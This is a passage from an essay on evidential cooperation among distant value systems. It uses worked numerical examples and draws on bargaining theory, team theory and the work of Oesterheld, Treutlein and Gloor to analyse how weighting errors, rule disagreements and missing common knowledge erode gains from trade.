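Gains from trade can also come from differences in circumstances. Suppose returns are linear and a trader's whole budget can create either t units for A or 1 − t units for B, where t is spread evenly between 0 and 1 among the holders of both value systems. A trader with t = 0.9 lives somewhere well suited to serving A, perhaps because of local resources. Without trade, each value system gets half a unit on average from each of its holders. If traders weight A and B equally, those with t above one half serve A, the rest serve B, and both value systems get 50% more than without trade.

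If each trader overweights its own values by k, an A-holder serves A whenever t is above 1/(1 + k). At k = 2, the A-holders who wrongly keep serving A are those with t between a third and a half. They would have been only somewhat better at serving B, so the waste is small. Traders keep 4k/(1 + k)² of the gains from trade, which is 89% at k = 2, 75% at k = 3 and 64% at k = 4. If all traders instead overweight A by k, the harm is smaller here than on the quarter circle, and B does worse than without trade only when k exceeds 2.41.

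Small errors lose little in that case because they affect only the traders who are close to indifferent. If all traders are in the same position, the gains from trade can disappear all at once. Suppose that every A-holder can create either 1 unit for A or 3 units for B, and every B-holder either 1 unit for B or 3 for A. If everyone serves the other value system, each value system gets 3 instead of 1. An A-holder who overweights A by a factor k values the first option at k and the second at 3, so it still serves B as long as k is below 3. If all traders overweight their own values by more than 3, they all serve themselves and the gains disappear.

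The threshold is the same when everyone makes the same error. If everyone overweights A by a factor of less than 3, both value systems still get 3. Beyond that, A-holders stop serving B while B-holders keep serving A, so A gets 4 and B gets nothing. This is an extreme version of Treutlein's remark that frontiers with corners tolerate slightly different weights, since here even large differences change nothing until they reach the threshold.

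The drop is sudden only if all traders make errors of the same size. If errors vary from trader to trader, some traders cross the threshold and others don't, so the gains decline gradually. The table shows the share of the gains kept in each case. In its last three rows, errors follow the bell curve described earlier.

| Errors in the weights | Square-root returns | Evenly spread skills | Same 3-to-1 advantage for everyone |
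| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone favours its own values by a factor of 2 | 82% | 89% | 100% |
| Everyone favours its own values by a factor of 4 | 51% | 64% | 0% |
| Everyone favours its own values by a factor of 9 | 25% | 36% | 0% |
| Typical error is a factor of 2, in either direction | 86% | 90% | 94% |
| Typical error is a factor of 4, in either direction | 66% | 73% | 79% |
| Typical error is a factor of 9, in either direction | 50% | 57% | 69% |

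In the last column, only errors towards one's own values do any harm, because an A-holder who overweights B was going to serve B anyway. If everyone erred by a factor of 4 in a random direction, half of the gains would remain instead of none.

The percentages in different columns refer to gains of different sizes, since trade adds 41% to each value system's total in the square-root example, 50% with evenly spread skills, and 200% when everyone has a 3-to-1 advantage. These examples are not meant to describe real civilisations, whose options probably include some of each kind. Still, the bell-curve rows suggest that unrelated errors of a factor of 4 would usually leave traders with more than half of the gains, unless returns are nearly linear and everyone's circumstances are alike.

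### Flat optima in other fields

Decision researchers have long known that a choice near the best one is often almost as good. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards (1973), in *Costs and Payoffs in Perceptual Research*, call this the problem of flat maxima and remark that people had already rediscovered it, "with dismay, perhaps a dozen times". It dismayed experimenters because they pay subjects to encourage careful responses, and flat maxima let careless subjects earn nearly as much.

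Von Winterfeldt and Edwards give the example of a subject who has to say which of two objects is brighter and earns a cent for each correct answer. The subject does best by choosing the first object whenever they think it is more than 50% likely to be the brighter one. If all degrees of confidence are equally common, von Winterfeldt and Edwards calculate that the subject could set this threshold anywhere between 25% and 75% and lose no more than about 8% of the best expected earnings. Even a subject who drew a new threshold at random before every answer would lose at most 12%. As in the traders' case, the loss grows with the square of the distance from the optimum.

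The baseline affects how flat an optimum looks. A subject who always gives the same answer, without looking, earns half a cent on average, while the best strategy earns three quarters of a cent. A subject who uses a threshold of 25% or 75% therefore loses 8% of the best strategy's earnings, but a quarter of what can be gained by paying attention. Traders who overweight their own values by a factor of 2 lose 5% of what they would have had under the correct weights, but 18% of their gains from trade. The larger percentage is the relevant one for deciding whether trade is worth the trouble. Von Winterfeldt and Edwards also warn that a small percentage of a very large stake is still a large loss, which would certainly apply to a compromise covering a large part of the universe.

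They expect flat maxima where the options form a continuum or lie close together. The quarter circle is such a case. The traders with a 3-to-1 advantage have only two options worth considering, and their gains vanish abruptly.

Related research studies weighted sums used for prediction, such as a formula an admissions office might use to predict how well students will do from their test scores, grades and other numbers. The psychologist Robyn Dawes presented evidence in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979) that such formulas beat expert intuition even when their weights aren't optimal, and that equal weights work quite well. Dawes had already argued in *Slitting the Decision Maker's Throat with Occam's Razor* (1972) that formulas with random weights predict better than human judges. *Robustness of equal weights* (Cook 2013) quotes Daniel Kahneman's conclusion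 from this research that equal weights are likely to predict new cases about as accurately as weights fitted to the original data.

In Kahneman's summary, the researcher makes the predictors comparable before adding them up, for instance by converting them to standard scores. Traders can't take this step for granted, so the research doesn't establish that they could just use equal weights. For utility functions, the step amounts to variance normalisation, which left Oesterheld's millionaire worse off than without trade. The research shows that the weights matter little once the scales are settled, but much of the traders' difficulty lies in settling the scales.

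Good predictors also tend to be correlated with one another. Strong students usually do well on several measures, so almost any positive weights will rank the students in a similar order. Value systems that compete for resources may favour different projects. Suppose that traders score many possible projects by their benefit to A and to B, with both sets of scores standardised. An A-holder gives A three times as much weight as B, and a B-holder does the opposite. If the benefits to A and B have a correlation of 0.5, the two holders' overall scores have a correlation of 0.85. If the benefits are uncorrelated, the correlation between the overall scores is 0.6, and if the benefits have a correlation of −0.5, it is 0.14. Errors in the weights therefore matter least when traders can choose among projects that benefit several value systems at once.

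The analogy fails for shared errors. If a formula gives test scores too little weight, its predictions may get slightly worse, but test scores have no interests. If all traders give B too little weight, B-holders lose something they care about. The compromise maximises a weighted sum, and because the maximum is flat, small errors in the weights barely reduce that sum. B's own total isn't at a maximum, since it would rise further if everyone gave B more weight, so even small errors change it.

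Flat maxima have a practical use when errors are divergent. *The Flat Maximum Effect and Linear Scoring Models for Prediction* (1986) argues that when several models perform about equally well, people can choose the one that is cheapest to build and easiest to use. In the square-root example with divergent errors, research that reduced all traders' errors from a factor of 1.5 to a factor of 1.1 would be worthwhile only if it took less than 3.6% of their resources. If the errors are shared, correcting them moves value between A and B, and B-holders might gain from research that took a much larger share.

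### More than two value systems

With n equally common value systems, a trader who overweights its own values by k still weights all the others correctly relative to one another. Each value system then gets

(n − 1 + k)/√(n − 1 + k²)

compared with √n under equal weights. As n grows, favouring oneself does less damage. Traders who count themselves double keep 82% of the gains when there are two value systems, 95% when there are ten and 99.5% when there are a hundred. At k = 9, they keep 25%, 41% and 78%. The extra weight on one's own values takes a smaller share of the budget when many other value systems also have a claim on it.

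Each added value system brings another weight to misjudge, so adding more doesn't dilute random errors in the same way. Suppose each trader misjudges each weight independently, typically by a factor of 2. Traders keep 77% of the gains with two value systems, and the share approaches 79% as the number grows. If the typical error is a factor of 3, the share falls from 62% with two value systems towards 55% with very many. But the gains are much larger in a big compromise. With a hundred value systems and typical errors of a factor of 2, each still gets nearly eight times what it would get without trade.

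When all traders underweight one value system by the same factor, it is better protected in a larger group because more traders are helping it. If everybody weights the other n − 1 value systems correctly, the neglected one does worse than without trade only when the factor exceeds √(n + 1). This threshold is 1.73 with two value systems, as before, but 3.3 with ten and 10 with a hundred.

However, the more value systems there are, the more likely it is that all traders badly underweight at least one of them. This is most likely to happen to value systems that, like C earlier, hardly anyone but their holders thinks of. A trader with unusual values can't count on others' errors to cancel out, even in a compromise with a hundred members.

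## When disagreement ends the trade

In the square-root example, traders who overweight their own values by a factor of 9 keep only a quarter of the gains, but they still do better than without trade. Trade collapses when a trader would have done better to stay out, or when it doesn't get the help it was counting on. This can happen even if every trader has good estimates of the weights. A trader that knows the warning signs can often foresee it.

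### When one choice says little about another

Cooperation in ECL is worthwhile only because a trader's choice is evidence about other traders' choices. Oesterheld lists as a limitation of his analysis that many of his arguments assume perfect correlation. That assumption is most plausible when a choice rests on reasons that every trader has. An A-holder who splits her resources evenly because A and B are equally common has a reason that B-holders share. If she gives B 37% because of her own survey and her own theory of how values evolve, few others will reach the same choice in the same way.

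Suppose an A-holder decides the same way as all other A-holders but only a fraction q of B-holders. The remaining B-holders decide independently of her. With equal numbers of holders, A gains from the even split only if q exceeds 0.414, the same threshold as in the original example. At q = 0.6, A gets 13% more than without trade, and at q = 0.3 it gets 8% less (own calculations).

A trader who knows the link is weak can give less. If the link is equally weak for B-holders, the best policy at q = 0.3 is for everyone to give the other value system about 8% of their resources, which still leaves each side 4% better off (own calculation). The trade fails when traders overestimate q and stick to the even split.

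It is easy to overestimate q because small differences add up. Suppose the decision to cooperate depends on four judgement calls. Other A-holders always make them as she does, but at each step only 80% of the B-holders who have agreed with her so far do so again. After four steps, 41% of B-holders are left, which is just below the threshold. If A-holders also diverged from her 20% of the time at each step, the even split would still be worthwhile, because her link to both groups would have weakened equally (own calculations). Disagreement therefore endangers the trade when it is more common between value systems than within them.

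In his second post for CLR, Lukas Gloor lists differences between traders, and many of them follow that division. Some value systems are more common, easier to benefit or more widely known than others. Some holders may have invested more in their current priorities or be more averse to risk. People whose aims partly oppose other people's may think about cooperation more often and discover ECL earlier. Holders of minority values may be drawn to whatever the larger community admires, and most people know more about their own cause and work harder for it. Civilisations differ in maturity, and later ones may contain more agents who think about ECL.

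Gloor argues that whether ECL fails depends on how abstractly traders describe their decision. All of them have an incentive to choose whichever general procedure would produce the largest gains if everyone followed it. Their choices of procedure can therefore be correlated even when the procedure leads them to different actions. For example, two traders may both follow the rule "do what you are unusually well placed to do", and one spends everything on A while the other spends everything on B.

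This reply works only if the traders' differences don't also affect which procedure they choose, and Gloor concedes that small asymmetries can break the link between their choices. He imagines someone who commits to a compromise as if she didn't yet know her own position, because she has a good feeling that she will end up on the winning side. She can't expect the same commitment from traders who lack that feeling. An A-holder can look for such problems by asking which of her reasons would still apply if she held B. If her decision depends on reasons that wouldn't, B-holders probably won't mirror it. Treutlein proves that if the traders' choices are entirely independent, only the ordinary equilibrium remains. Under separable utilities, this means that they all pursue their own values.

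### Different ideas of a fair bargain

Traders may also agree on all the facts but choose different bargaining rules. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) studies this problem for AI systems trained to maximise different welfare functions, which are formulas for ranking outcomes by fairness. Two uncontroversial requirements are that the outcome should be Pareto optimal and that the formula should not depend on which player is which. When the players' positions are unequal, these requirements can still leave several reasonable outcomes, so systems with different formulas may fail to coordinate.

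In Treutlein's example, Alice has 10 units of resources and Bob has 5, and disagreement over which bargaining solution to use does almost no harm. Under the Nash solution, each spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution gives both people the same fraction of the most they could gain. If that maximum only counts outcomes that leave the other person no worse off than without trade, Alice could reach 12.5 and Bob 4.47, and each again spends about 1.85 units on Bob's goals. Treutlein defines the maximum without that restriction, which raises the amount each spends to about 2.02. If Alice spends 1.85 and Bob 2.02, she gets 11.13 and he gets 3.93. If they had agreed, Bob could have had 0.001 more without Alice getting less (own calculations).

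With two value systems, mixing rules does little harm if utilities are separable and returns diminish smoothly, so that each set of weights determines one action. A trader who switches to a rule with more weight on A then never produces less for A or more for B. So under any mixture of rules, A gets at least what it would get if everybody used the rule least favourable to A. If A would gain from trade under that rule, it also gains under the mixture, and the same holds for B (own derivation). The guarantee fails for straight-line trade-offs, where the same weights allow many different actions and a trader can end up at −0.5.

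It also fails with three value systems. Suppose each has one holder. The A-holder can create either 1 unit for A or 2 units each for B and C. The B-holder can create 1 unit for B or 3 for A, and the C-holder 1 for C or 3 for A. Rule 1 weights A, B and C in the ratio 1:1:4, and rule 2 weights them 1:4:1. Under both rules, the A-holder works for B and C. Only the B-holder helps A in return under rule 1, and only the C-holder does under rule 2.

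| Rules in use | A gets | B gets | C gets |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Everyone uses rule 1 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| Everyone uses rule 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| B-holder uses rule 2, C-holder uses rule 1 | 0 | 3 | 3 |

Either rule would have tripled A's total if everyone had used it. In the last row, the B-holder and the C-holder each leave helping A to the other, and A gets nothing (own calculation). If there were many holders of each value system and they chose between the rules at random, half of the B-holders and half of the C-holders would help A, and A would get 3 on average. The A-holders lose when people's choice of rule correlates with their values, as it would if people tended to find the rule that favours them more convincing. A trader can check for this by working out who would help its value system under each plausible rule. If the helpers are the same under every rule,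 the disagreement poses little risk to it.

### Knowing what others know

Standard bargaining models assume that the description of the situation is common knowledge, meaning that everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Distant traders can't establish common knowledge. Rubinstein (1989), in *The Electronic Mail Game*, showed that a long but finite chain of such knowledge can be a poor substitute for it.

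In his game, two players each choose a safe or a risky action. Playing safe is usually best for both, but sometimes an opportunity makes it better for both to take the risk. A player who takes the risk alone loses more than joint success would have brought. Only player 1 learns whether the opportunity exists. If it does, her computer sends a message to player 2's computer, which automatically confirms it. Her computer confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small chance of getting lost, and the exchange ends when one does.

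If player 2 receives no message, he should conclude that there is probably no opportunity and play safe. Now suppose that player 1's computer has sent its first message and received no confirmation. Either her message or his confirmation got lost. If 1% of messages get lost, the chance that it was hers is 50.25%, because his could only get lost if hers arrived (own calculation). If hers got lost, he is playing safe. She would lose more from a lone attempt than she would gain from joint success, so she shouldn't take the risk when she is more likely than not to be alone. The same reasoning applies to player 2 if he hears nothing after his first confirmation, and to every later step. Even after 50 messages, when both players know about the opportunity and each knows that the other knows, they play safe. According to *Faulty Communication*, the result also holds with more realistic message timing,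 and with more than two players provided they never all meet at once.

Monderer and Samet (1989), in *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs*, offered a better measure of how close people are to common knowledge. A fact is common p-belief if everybody gives it a probability of at least p, everybody gives a probability of at least p to everybody doing so, and so on without end. The weakest belief in the chain matters more than the number of steps. In the electronic mail game, the player still waiting for a confirmation always thinks it slightly less than 50% likely that the last message arrived, so the opportunity is never common p-belief for any p above one half, however many messages get through. If joint success brings 10 and a lone attempt loses 15, a player needs to be at least 60% confident that the other will join (own calculations).

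*Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) changes how the players learn about the opportunity. A mediator informs both of them in the same way. A player who has heard from the mediator knows how likely it is that the other has heard too, and neither waits for a confirmation. The players can coordinate as long as messages rarely fail. With the payoffs above and independent failures, they could still coordinate if up to 40% of the mediator's messages got lost (own calculation).

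Distant traders are more like the players with a mediator than Rubinstein's players, because they reach the argument for ECL separately and none expects a reply. Suppose every trader who has worked through the argument thinks a given partner is 70% likely to have done so too. When two partners have both worked through it, that fact is common 70%-belief between them, which would be enough in the example. But this assumes that each assigns the same probability to the other having worked through the argument, and traders with different priors may not.

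Much of the compromise doesn't depend on what traders believe about one another. If utilities are additively separable, an A-holder who has settled on equal weights does best to give B half of her resources, whatever B-holders do and whatever they believe about her. Other traders' beliefs matter to her when she decides whether to join and which weights to use. After that, a mistaken belief lowers her payoff only in proportion to the size of the mistake. If she expects all B-holders to cooperate and 10% don't, A gets 1.34 instead of 1.41, still far above the no-trade outcome of 1 (own calculation).

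### Projects that need enough contributors

Separability fails for projects that achieve nothing unless enough traders take part. Suppose 20 traders can each contribute to a project at a cost of 1. In one version, each contribution brings every trader 0.25. In the other, every trader gets 5 if at least 15 contribute and nothing otherwise. The two versions are worth the same if all 20 contribute. The table shows each trader's expected gain if all contribute independently with a given probability (own calculations).

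| Chance that each trader contributes | Benefits add up | At least 15 must contribute |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 90% | 3.6 | 4.0 |
| 80% | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| 70% | 2.8 | 1.4 |
| 60% | 2.4 | 0.03 |
| 50% | 2.0 | −0.4 |

When each contributor's benefits add up, a fall in participation from 90% to 60% reduces the gain from trade by a third. When the project needs 15 contributors, the same fall eliminates nearly all of the gain, and at 50% participation everyone would have done better without trade. Common p-belief matters again in this second case, because each trader's best choice depends on what it expects the others to do, which depends on what they expect of one another.

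Oesterheld gives a purer case, adapted from Hofstadter. A trillionaire invites 20 people to reply to her letter. If exactly five reply, each of them gets a billion dollars, and otherwise nobody gets anything. Total winnings are highest when exactly five reply, but that doesn't settle which five should. Identical reasoners would all reply or all stay silent, so each has to leave the choice to chance. The best policy is for each person to reply with a probability of one quarter, which gives the group about a 20% chance of winning.

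The players must also agree on how many of them there are, which distant traders couldn't know. If all 20 believed there were 40 players, each would reply with probability one eighth, and the chance of success would fall to 6%. If they believed there were only 10, the chance would be 1.5% (own calculations).

If the trillionaire printed a different number from 1 to 20 on the back of each letter, the players could succeed every time by having only those with numbers 1 to 5 reply. Nobody would need to propose this, because the first five numbers stand out. Game theorists call such a solution a Schelling point. People on Earth often coordinate through conventions, such as which side of the road to drive on, but Oesterheld notes that distant traders share none.

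He warns people whose values are mostly separable not to ignore these problems, even though they apparently could. He suspects that most people who care about distant places are in this group. The compromise also has to serve traders with non-separable values, and someone who leaves those values out makes it more likely that others will leave out hers. Serving those traders doesn't have to mean joining projects that require many contributors, though. A trader can identify risky projects by asking what its own contribution would achieve if a third of the expected partners didn't take part.

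### What talking would repair

Clifton (2021), in *Collaborative game specification*, gives a small example of how noisy estimates can ruin coordination. In the game of Chicken, each player can yield or insist. Each prefers to insist while the other yields, but both do badly if both insist. Two artificial agents each see a slightly distorted copy of the payoffs. By default, each works out which of the two one-sided outcomes has the higher total in its own copy, and plays its part in that outcome. The distortions are independent, so a quarter of the time each agent concludes that the other should yield, and both insist. Another quarter of the time, both yield (own calculation).

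Clifton proposes that the agents first report their copies of the payoffs to each other, then average the two reports and act on the result. An agent might skew its report in its own favour, so each refuses to combine reports that differ too much. This discourages lying, but it also makes the agents sometimes fail to agree on a common description of the payoffs even when both want one.

The averaged payoffs may still be wrong, but both agents now act on the same ones and avoid the crash. Talking turns a divergent error into a shared error. That would be a doubtful improvement in the square-root example, where divergent errors mostly cancel and a shared error moves value from one side to the other. In Chicken, a shared error does the agents little harm, while a divergent one can be disastrous. Traders who can't talk should therefore be warier of projects that require them to match one another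 than of projects in which each does its part separately.

### Subgroups that do better alone

Some traders may do better in a smaller compromise than in the full one. In one of Treutlein's examples, player 1 can create 3 units for herself, 2.5 each for herself and player 2, or 2 each for all three players. Player 2 has the same options with the roles reversed. Player 3 can create 3 units for himself or half a unit for each of the others.

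| Arrangement | Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 3 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Players 1 and 2 cooperate as a pair | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Full compromise under the Nash solution | 4.33 | 4.33 | 5.67 |

Everyone gains from the full compromise, but players 1 and 2 would each get 0.67 more by compromising only with each other. Player 3 gets the largest gain because he is easy to help, but he has little to offer and contributes nothing to the others. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution has the same weakness, since it also gives him the largest gain.

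An outcome is stable in this sense if no subgroup could make all its members better off by leaving. Treutlein proves that at least one stable outcome always exists if utilities are additively separable, assuming that outsiders form whatever compromises they like but don't make threats. Here, one stable outcome is the pair's, with 5, 5 and 3. But a stable outcome can leave an outsider worse off than no trade. In another of his examples, players 1 and 2 get 5 each when everyone pursues their own values, and player 3 gets 15, mostly as a side effect of what the other two do. If players 1 and 2 cooperate on a goal they share, they get 8 each and player 3 falls to 5. A three-way compromise could give the three players 6, 6 and 17, but the pair would have to give up 2 units each. No arrangement gives the pair 8 each and leaves player 3 with the original 15.

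In these examples everyone knows what the others can contribute. Distant traders have to estimate this, and if their estimates differ, they will have different subgroups in mind. With ten value systems there are 1,013 possible groups of two or more. Suppose that in the square-root example three value systems, A, B and C, have one holder each. If all three holders cooperate, each value system gets 1.73. But if the A-holder expects to pair with the B-holder, while the B- and C-holders expect to pair with each other, B gets 2.12, C gets 1.41 and A gets only 0.71, less than without trade. If each holder picked one of the other two at random, each value system would get 1.41 on average, but there would be a one-in-four chance that nobody picked A (own calculations).

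A trader can judge whether the full compromise is likely to hold by comparing what each value system's holders contribute with what they receive. The more some groups receive without contributing, the more the others stand to gain by leaving.

Oesterheld argues against leaving by imagining six people in a circle, each of whom can give the next person $5 or keep $2. Nobody can repay the person who helped them. If all six refuse to help anyone who can't help them back, each gets $2, but if all of them give, each gets $5. By analogy, a pair that excludes player 3 because he has little to offer gets evidence that stronger traders, whom the pair can't help, will exclude the pair for the same reason. In Treutlein's example there are no stronger traders, so the pair does better alone. In a large universe there may be many, but the argument deters the pair only if the pair is confident that they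 exist and that their decisions mirror its own.

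## Simple rules that traders can share without talking

Several of the failures described so far began when traders worked carefully but separately and reached different answers. Because they can't communicate, they can narrow the gap only by choosing methods that leave less room for disagreement. A trader using such a method usually has to ignore some of its own evidence or do less for unusual value systems.

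### Rules that strangers would both find

Schelling points, or focal points, are named after the economist Thomas Schelling. The numbers 1 to 5 in the trillionaire's lottery are an example. Exact copies don't need a focal point, because they would agree even if they picked 3, 7, 8, 11 and 12. Oesterheld notes that a focal point helps other players even if their choices don't correlate at all, as long as each expects most of the others to choose it. A tiny practical advantage is often enough to make an option stand out. For example, when someone wants a window opened, the person sitting nearest usually does it because she has the shortest walk.

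Distant traders share no customs, so their focal points have to come from mathematics or from the problem itself. Treutlein looks for them in bargaining theory. He starts with four requirements for a compromise: nobody should lose by it, it should be Pareto optimal, and neither rescaling a player's utility function nor swapping the players' labels should change it. Many solutions meet all four, but adding either of two further requirements leaves only the Nash solution. One is that removing options nobody chose shouldn't change the choice. The other, from the economist Terje Lensberg, is that if some players keep their payoffs and the rest renegotiate what remains, the rest should get the same payoffs as before. A model in which players take turns making offers also leads to the Nash solution, as the chance that talks break down between offers shrinks to zero.

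A stranger could find the Nash solution by any of these routes, which is better evidence that others will find it than its fame on Earth. Still, Treutlein concedes in a footnote that the argument is informal. It assumes that if one agent finds plausible requirements, similar agents will find the same ones. The requirements are also open to dispute. The one about labels ignores how much each player contributes, which Treutlein himself thinks should matter for fairness. A civilisation more concerned about contributions might start from different requirements.

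Traders who agree on the formula still have to estimate for themselves how common each value system is and what it would get without trade. A rule that needs fewer estimates gives them less to disagree about.

### When a crude shared rule beats careful estimates

The simplest rule is to give every value system the same weight. Suppose the square-root example has 10 A-holders for every 7 B-holders, and the right weights are proportional to these numbers, or 1.43 to 1. The right weights then point 35 degrees from the A axis on the quarter circle, and equal weights point 45 degrees from it. Traders who use equal weights are all off by 10 degrees in the same direction.

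Now suppose traders estimate the weights themselves. Their estimates are right on average, but half are 20 degrees too close to A and the other half 20 degrees too close to B. The first group of traders weights A 3.7 times as much as B, and the second weights B 1.4 times as much as A. These errors are no larger than the earlier sections led us to expect. The table shows the results for a group of 17 traders (own calculations).

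| Weights that traders use | A gets | B gets | Loss in the weighted sum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No trade | 10 | 7 | 28% |
| The right weights | 13.9 | 9.7 | – |
| Equal weights | 12.0 | 12.0 | 1.5% |
| Private estimates, 20 degrees off | 13.1 | 9.2 | 6% |

The loss grows with the square of the error, so a crude rule that is 10 degrees off loses a quarter as much as unbiased estimates that are 20 degrees off. If returns barely diminish (resources raised to the power 0.9), then with the same weights the crude rule loses 9% and private estimates lose 14% (own calculation).

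But private estimates do better than equal weights if their errors are smaller than 10 degrees. At 10 degrees, when half of the traders use equal weights and the other half 2.1 to 1, the two methods tie. Private estimates can also do better with larger errors if the right weights are further from equal. With estimates 20 degrees off, the methods tie when A deserves 2.1 times B's weight, and private estimates do better when A deserves more than that.

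In the table, though, A-holders do worse with equal weights than with private estimates. Equal weights give A 12.0 and private estimates give it 13.1, because the crude rule is a shared error that moves value to B. An A-holder who doesn't know which value system is more common might accept this risk. One who is confident that A is more common would refuse, and she should expect other A-holders with the same evidence to refuse too.

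Equal weights also require traders to agree on a list, since anyone who lists two versions of A gives it double weight.

### Using only what everyone knows

A trader could instead calculate the weights in detail, using only information that every trader has, such as mathematics, physics and the general theory of evolution. Everyone who did this correctly would get the same weights. But each trader would have to ignore what it had learned from its own planet, values and circumstances.

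By the trader's own estimate, this can lose much of the gain from trade. In the earlier example, an A-holder who believes that 68% of other traders share her values expects the best compromise to give her 10.5% more than no trade. If everyone ignores the evidence from their own values and splits their resources evenly, she expects only 4% more (own calculation).

Ignoring evidence can also help, as Oesterheld shows with two agents and a remote-controlled cake machine. Agent 1 likes strawberry twice as much as vanilla, and agent 2 likes vanilla twice as much as strawberry. On day one, they know that the machine will make only one flavour but not which. On day two, they learn the flavour, and each presses one of two buttons. The first button sends some cake to the agent who presses it, and the second sends 20% more than that to the other agent.

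On day one, the agents' positions are symmetrical, so equal weights seem fair. Under those weights, all the cake goes to whichever agent prefers the flavour. If the flavour turns out to be vanilla, agent 1 gets nothing, although without the compromise she could have sent some to herself. Oesterheld suggests that on day two the more natural choice is to double agent 1's weight, so that each agent sends cake to the other.

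Suppose an agent can send itself 1 unit of cake, and each flavour is equally likely. On day one, each agent expects a utility of 2.2 if both keep to equal weights, 1.8 if they choose new weights on day two, and 1.5 if they don't cooperate (own calculations). Both would do best to commit to equal weights on day one and ignore what they learn afterwards. Decision theorists call such a policy updateless, because the agent doesn't let new information change a plan that was best in advance.

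Oesterheld concludes that information that would shift the weights could be harmful, and that traders should commit to updatelessness before they encounter it. Even research into whether the compromise benefits one's own values could do harm if it precedes that commitment. He doubts that the problem is large in practice, because shifting the weights much would take broad and reliable knowledge of what traders everywhere can do. You learn little about other universes from finding that some weights work against your values in this one.

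Lukas Gloor, in his second CLR post, is more sceptical, though he warns that his treatment is probably confused in parts. He doubts that people could keep such a commitment after learning that they had lost by it. He also thinks it may be too late to make one, because even someone who has thought little about the matter has a rough idea whether her values stand to gain, and a commitment made in the hope of winning is, as explained earlier, poor evidence about what others will do. Gloor would promise only that, if he later concludes that committing would have been rational, he will act as though he had committed earlier.

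### What team theory adds

Traders who have adopted the same compromise objective are much like the teams studied by the economists Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner. The members of such a team share one goal but observe different things. The team chooses in advance how each member should respond to whatever she observes, and the members then act without pooling their information.

Suppose that the right weight vector typically points 10 degrees away from equal weights, on either side, and that a trader's own estimate of it is typically 20 degrees off. If we treat the loss as proportional to the square of the error, each trader does best to start from equal weights and move one fifth of the way towards its own estimate. This loses about 1.2% of the weighted sum, compared with 1.5% if traders ignore their estimates and 6% if they follow them fully (own calculations).

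Now suppose two traders also need to match, so they lose the square of the gap between their choices as well as the squares of their own errors. They should then move only a ninth of the way (own calculation). The more traders need to match, the less each should rely on information that only she has. When utilities are additively separable, traders don't need to match, so they should discount private evidence according to how unreliable it is rather than ignore it. Discounting also gives a reason for Gloor's advice to flatten the distribution of value systems observed on Earth, which moves any estimate towards equal weights.

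The comparison with teams is limited because a team can meet beforehand to choose its rules, and its members already agree on the goal. Traders have to guess the rules that others will use, and the weights they are trying to estimate are part of the goal. An A-holder and a B-holder who start from different priors would discount their evidence by different amounts.

### A procedure for people with limited time

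Oesterheld calls a formal solution neither necessary nor sufficient for cooperation, and it may not be the best guide for humans. Most people negotiate well enough with an intuitive sense of fairness, and a formula would be of little use to people who can't formally describe even their own values. He offers rules of thumb instead. For example, if roughly equal numbers of traders support the two sides of an issue, no trader should put resources into it, because the two efforts would cancel out. If something is only mildly useful to one trader but very valuable to others, that trader should use it for the others' benefit.

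Gloor combines rules like these into a procedure that he says errs on the side of being too simple:

1. Start with the value systems found on Earth, and flatten their distribution as described earlier.
2. Find out which projects each value system's supporters would most like to see, by asking them or by checking their reasoning.
3. For value systems you don't know well, let chance decide whether you study them, with higher odds for the more common ones.
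4. Adjust the projects so that they help more value systems and harm fewer, and drop those that mostly set one group against another.
5. Look for projects that are good for nearly everyone but that nobody would have put at the top of their own list.
6. Give extra weight to value systems that lost unusually much through these adjustments.
7. Choose the project for which you are best suited compared with other people who take ECL seriously. If several seem equally suitable, draw one at random, using the weights.
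8. Watch for cheap ways to help other value systems, perhaps by spending an hour each month on one drawn at random.
9. Where possible, divide the work with other people who take ECL seriously.
10. Check the plan against Oesterheld's rules of thumb, in case it has led to something crazy.

Gloor proposes that people compare themselves only with others on Earth, since nobody can estimate how well suited they are to a task compared with unknown agents elsewhere. He thinks people lose little by this restriction.

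The random draw in the third step reduces the learning burden calculated earlier. If studying each value system takes 5% of a trader's resources and each trader studies only nine others, chosen at random, each value system gets on average 2.35 times what it would get without trade. This holds however many value systems there are, as long as there are enough traders for the draws to even out (own calculation). Traders can therefore include rare value systems without every trader studying each one.

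Gloor warns that such a lottery works only if people follow through on unlikely results. Someone may promise to work on an obscure cause if she rolls five sixes in a row, a 1 in 7,776 chance, while knowing that she wouldn't do it. Her choice not to follow through is evidence that others won't either, and a rare value system that depends on such promises then gets nothing.

He admits that many steps come down to intuition, which leaves room for bias. He hopes that people who honestly try to be impartial will err in either direction about equally often. Earlier calculations support this when errors are independent, but not when a bias is widespread, because if everyone takes the same shortcut, the value systems it leaves out lose everywhere at once.

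### Following a different rule from the one you think you follow

Gloor worries most about "superrationalizing", a term he first heard from Carl Shulman. It means believing that you follow one cooperation heuristic while your behaviour follows another. A trader's choice is evidence only about others who choose in the same way, so the rule that matters is the one that produced the choice.

Gloor illustrates the mistake with two invented value systems. The Straightforwardists want much the same projects as most other traders, while the Complicatedists care little for those projects. A Straightforwardist might argue that everyone should keep things simple and do whatever helps many value systems. This rule suits her very well, which may be why she saw no need to think further. The Complicatedists don't have that reason to stop thinking, so her choice is poor evidence that they will adopt the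 same rule.

A Complicatedist can make the opposite mistake. Afraid that a crude compromise will overlook her, she adopts a policy of taking great care not to neglect any value system, and spends her time on the Supercomplicatedists, who are few and even harder to help. She hopes that others will take the same care with her values. But she is careful because her own values are at risk, and most traders aren't in that position.

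Gloor also describes a Complicatedist who trusts the others too much. She works on a popular project that does nothing for her values, expecting her diligence to correlate with that of the traders who are well placed to help her. But if she never checked whether she was well placed to help some rare value system, she has been less diligent than she needs them to be. It is easy to choose a popular project without checking, because such projects tend to confer status and agreeable people may dislike standing apart.

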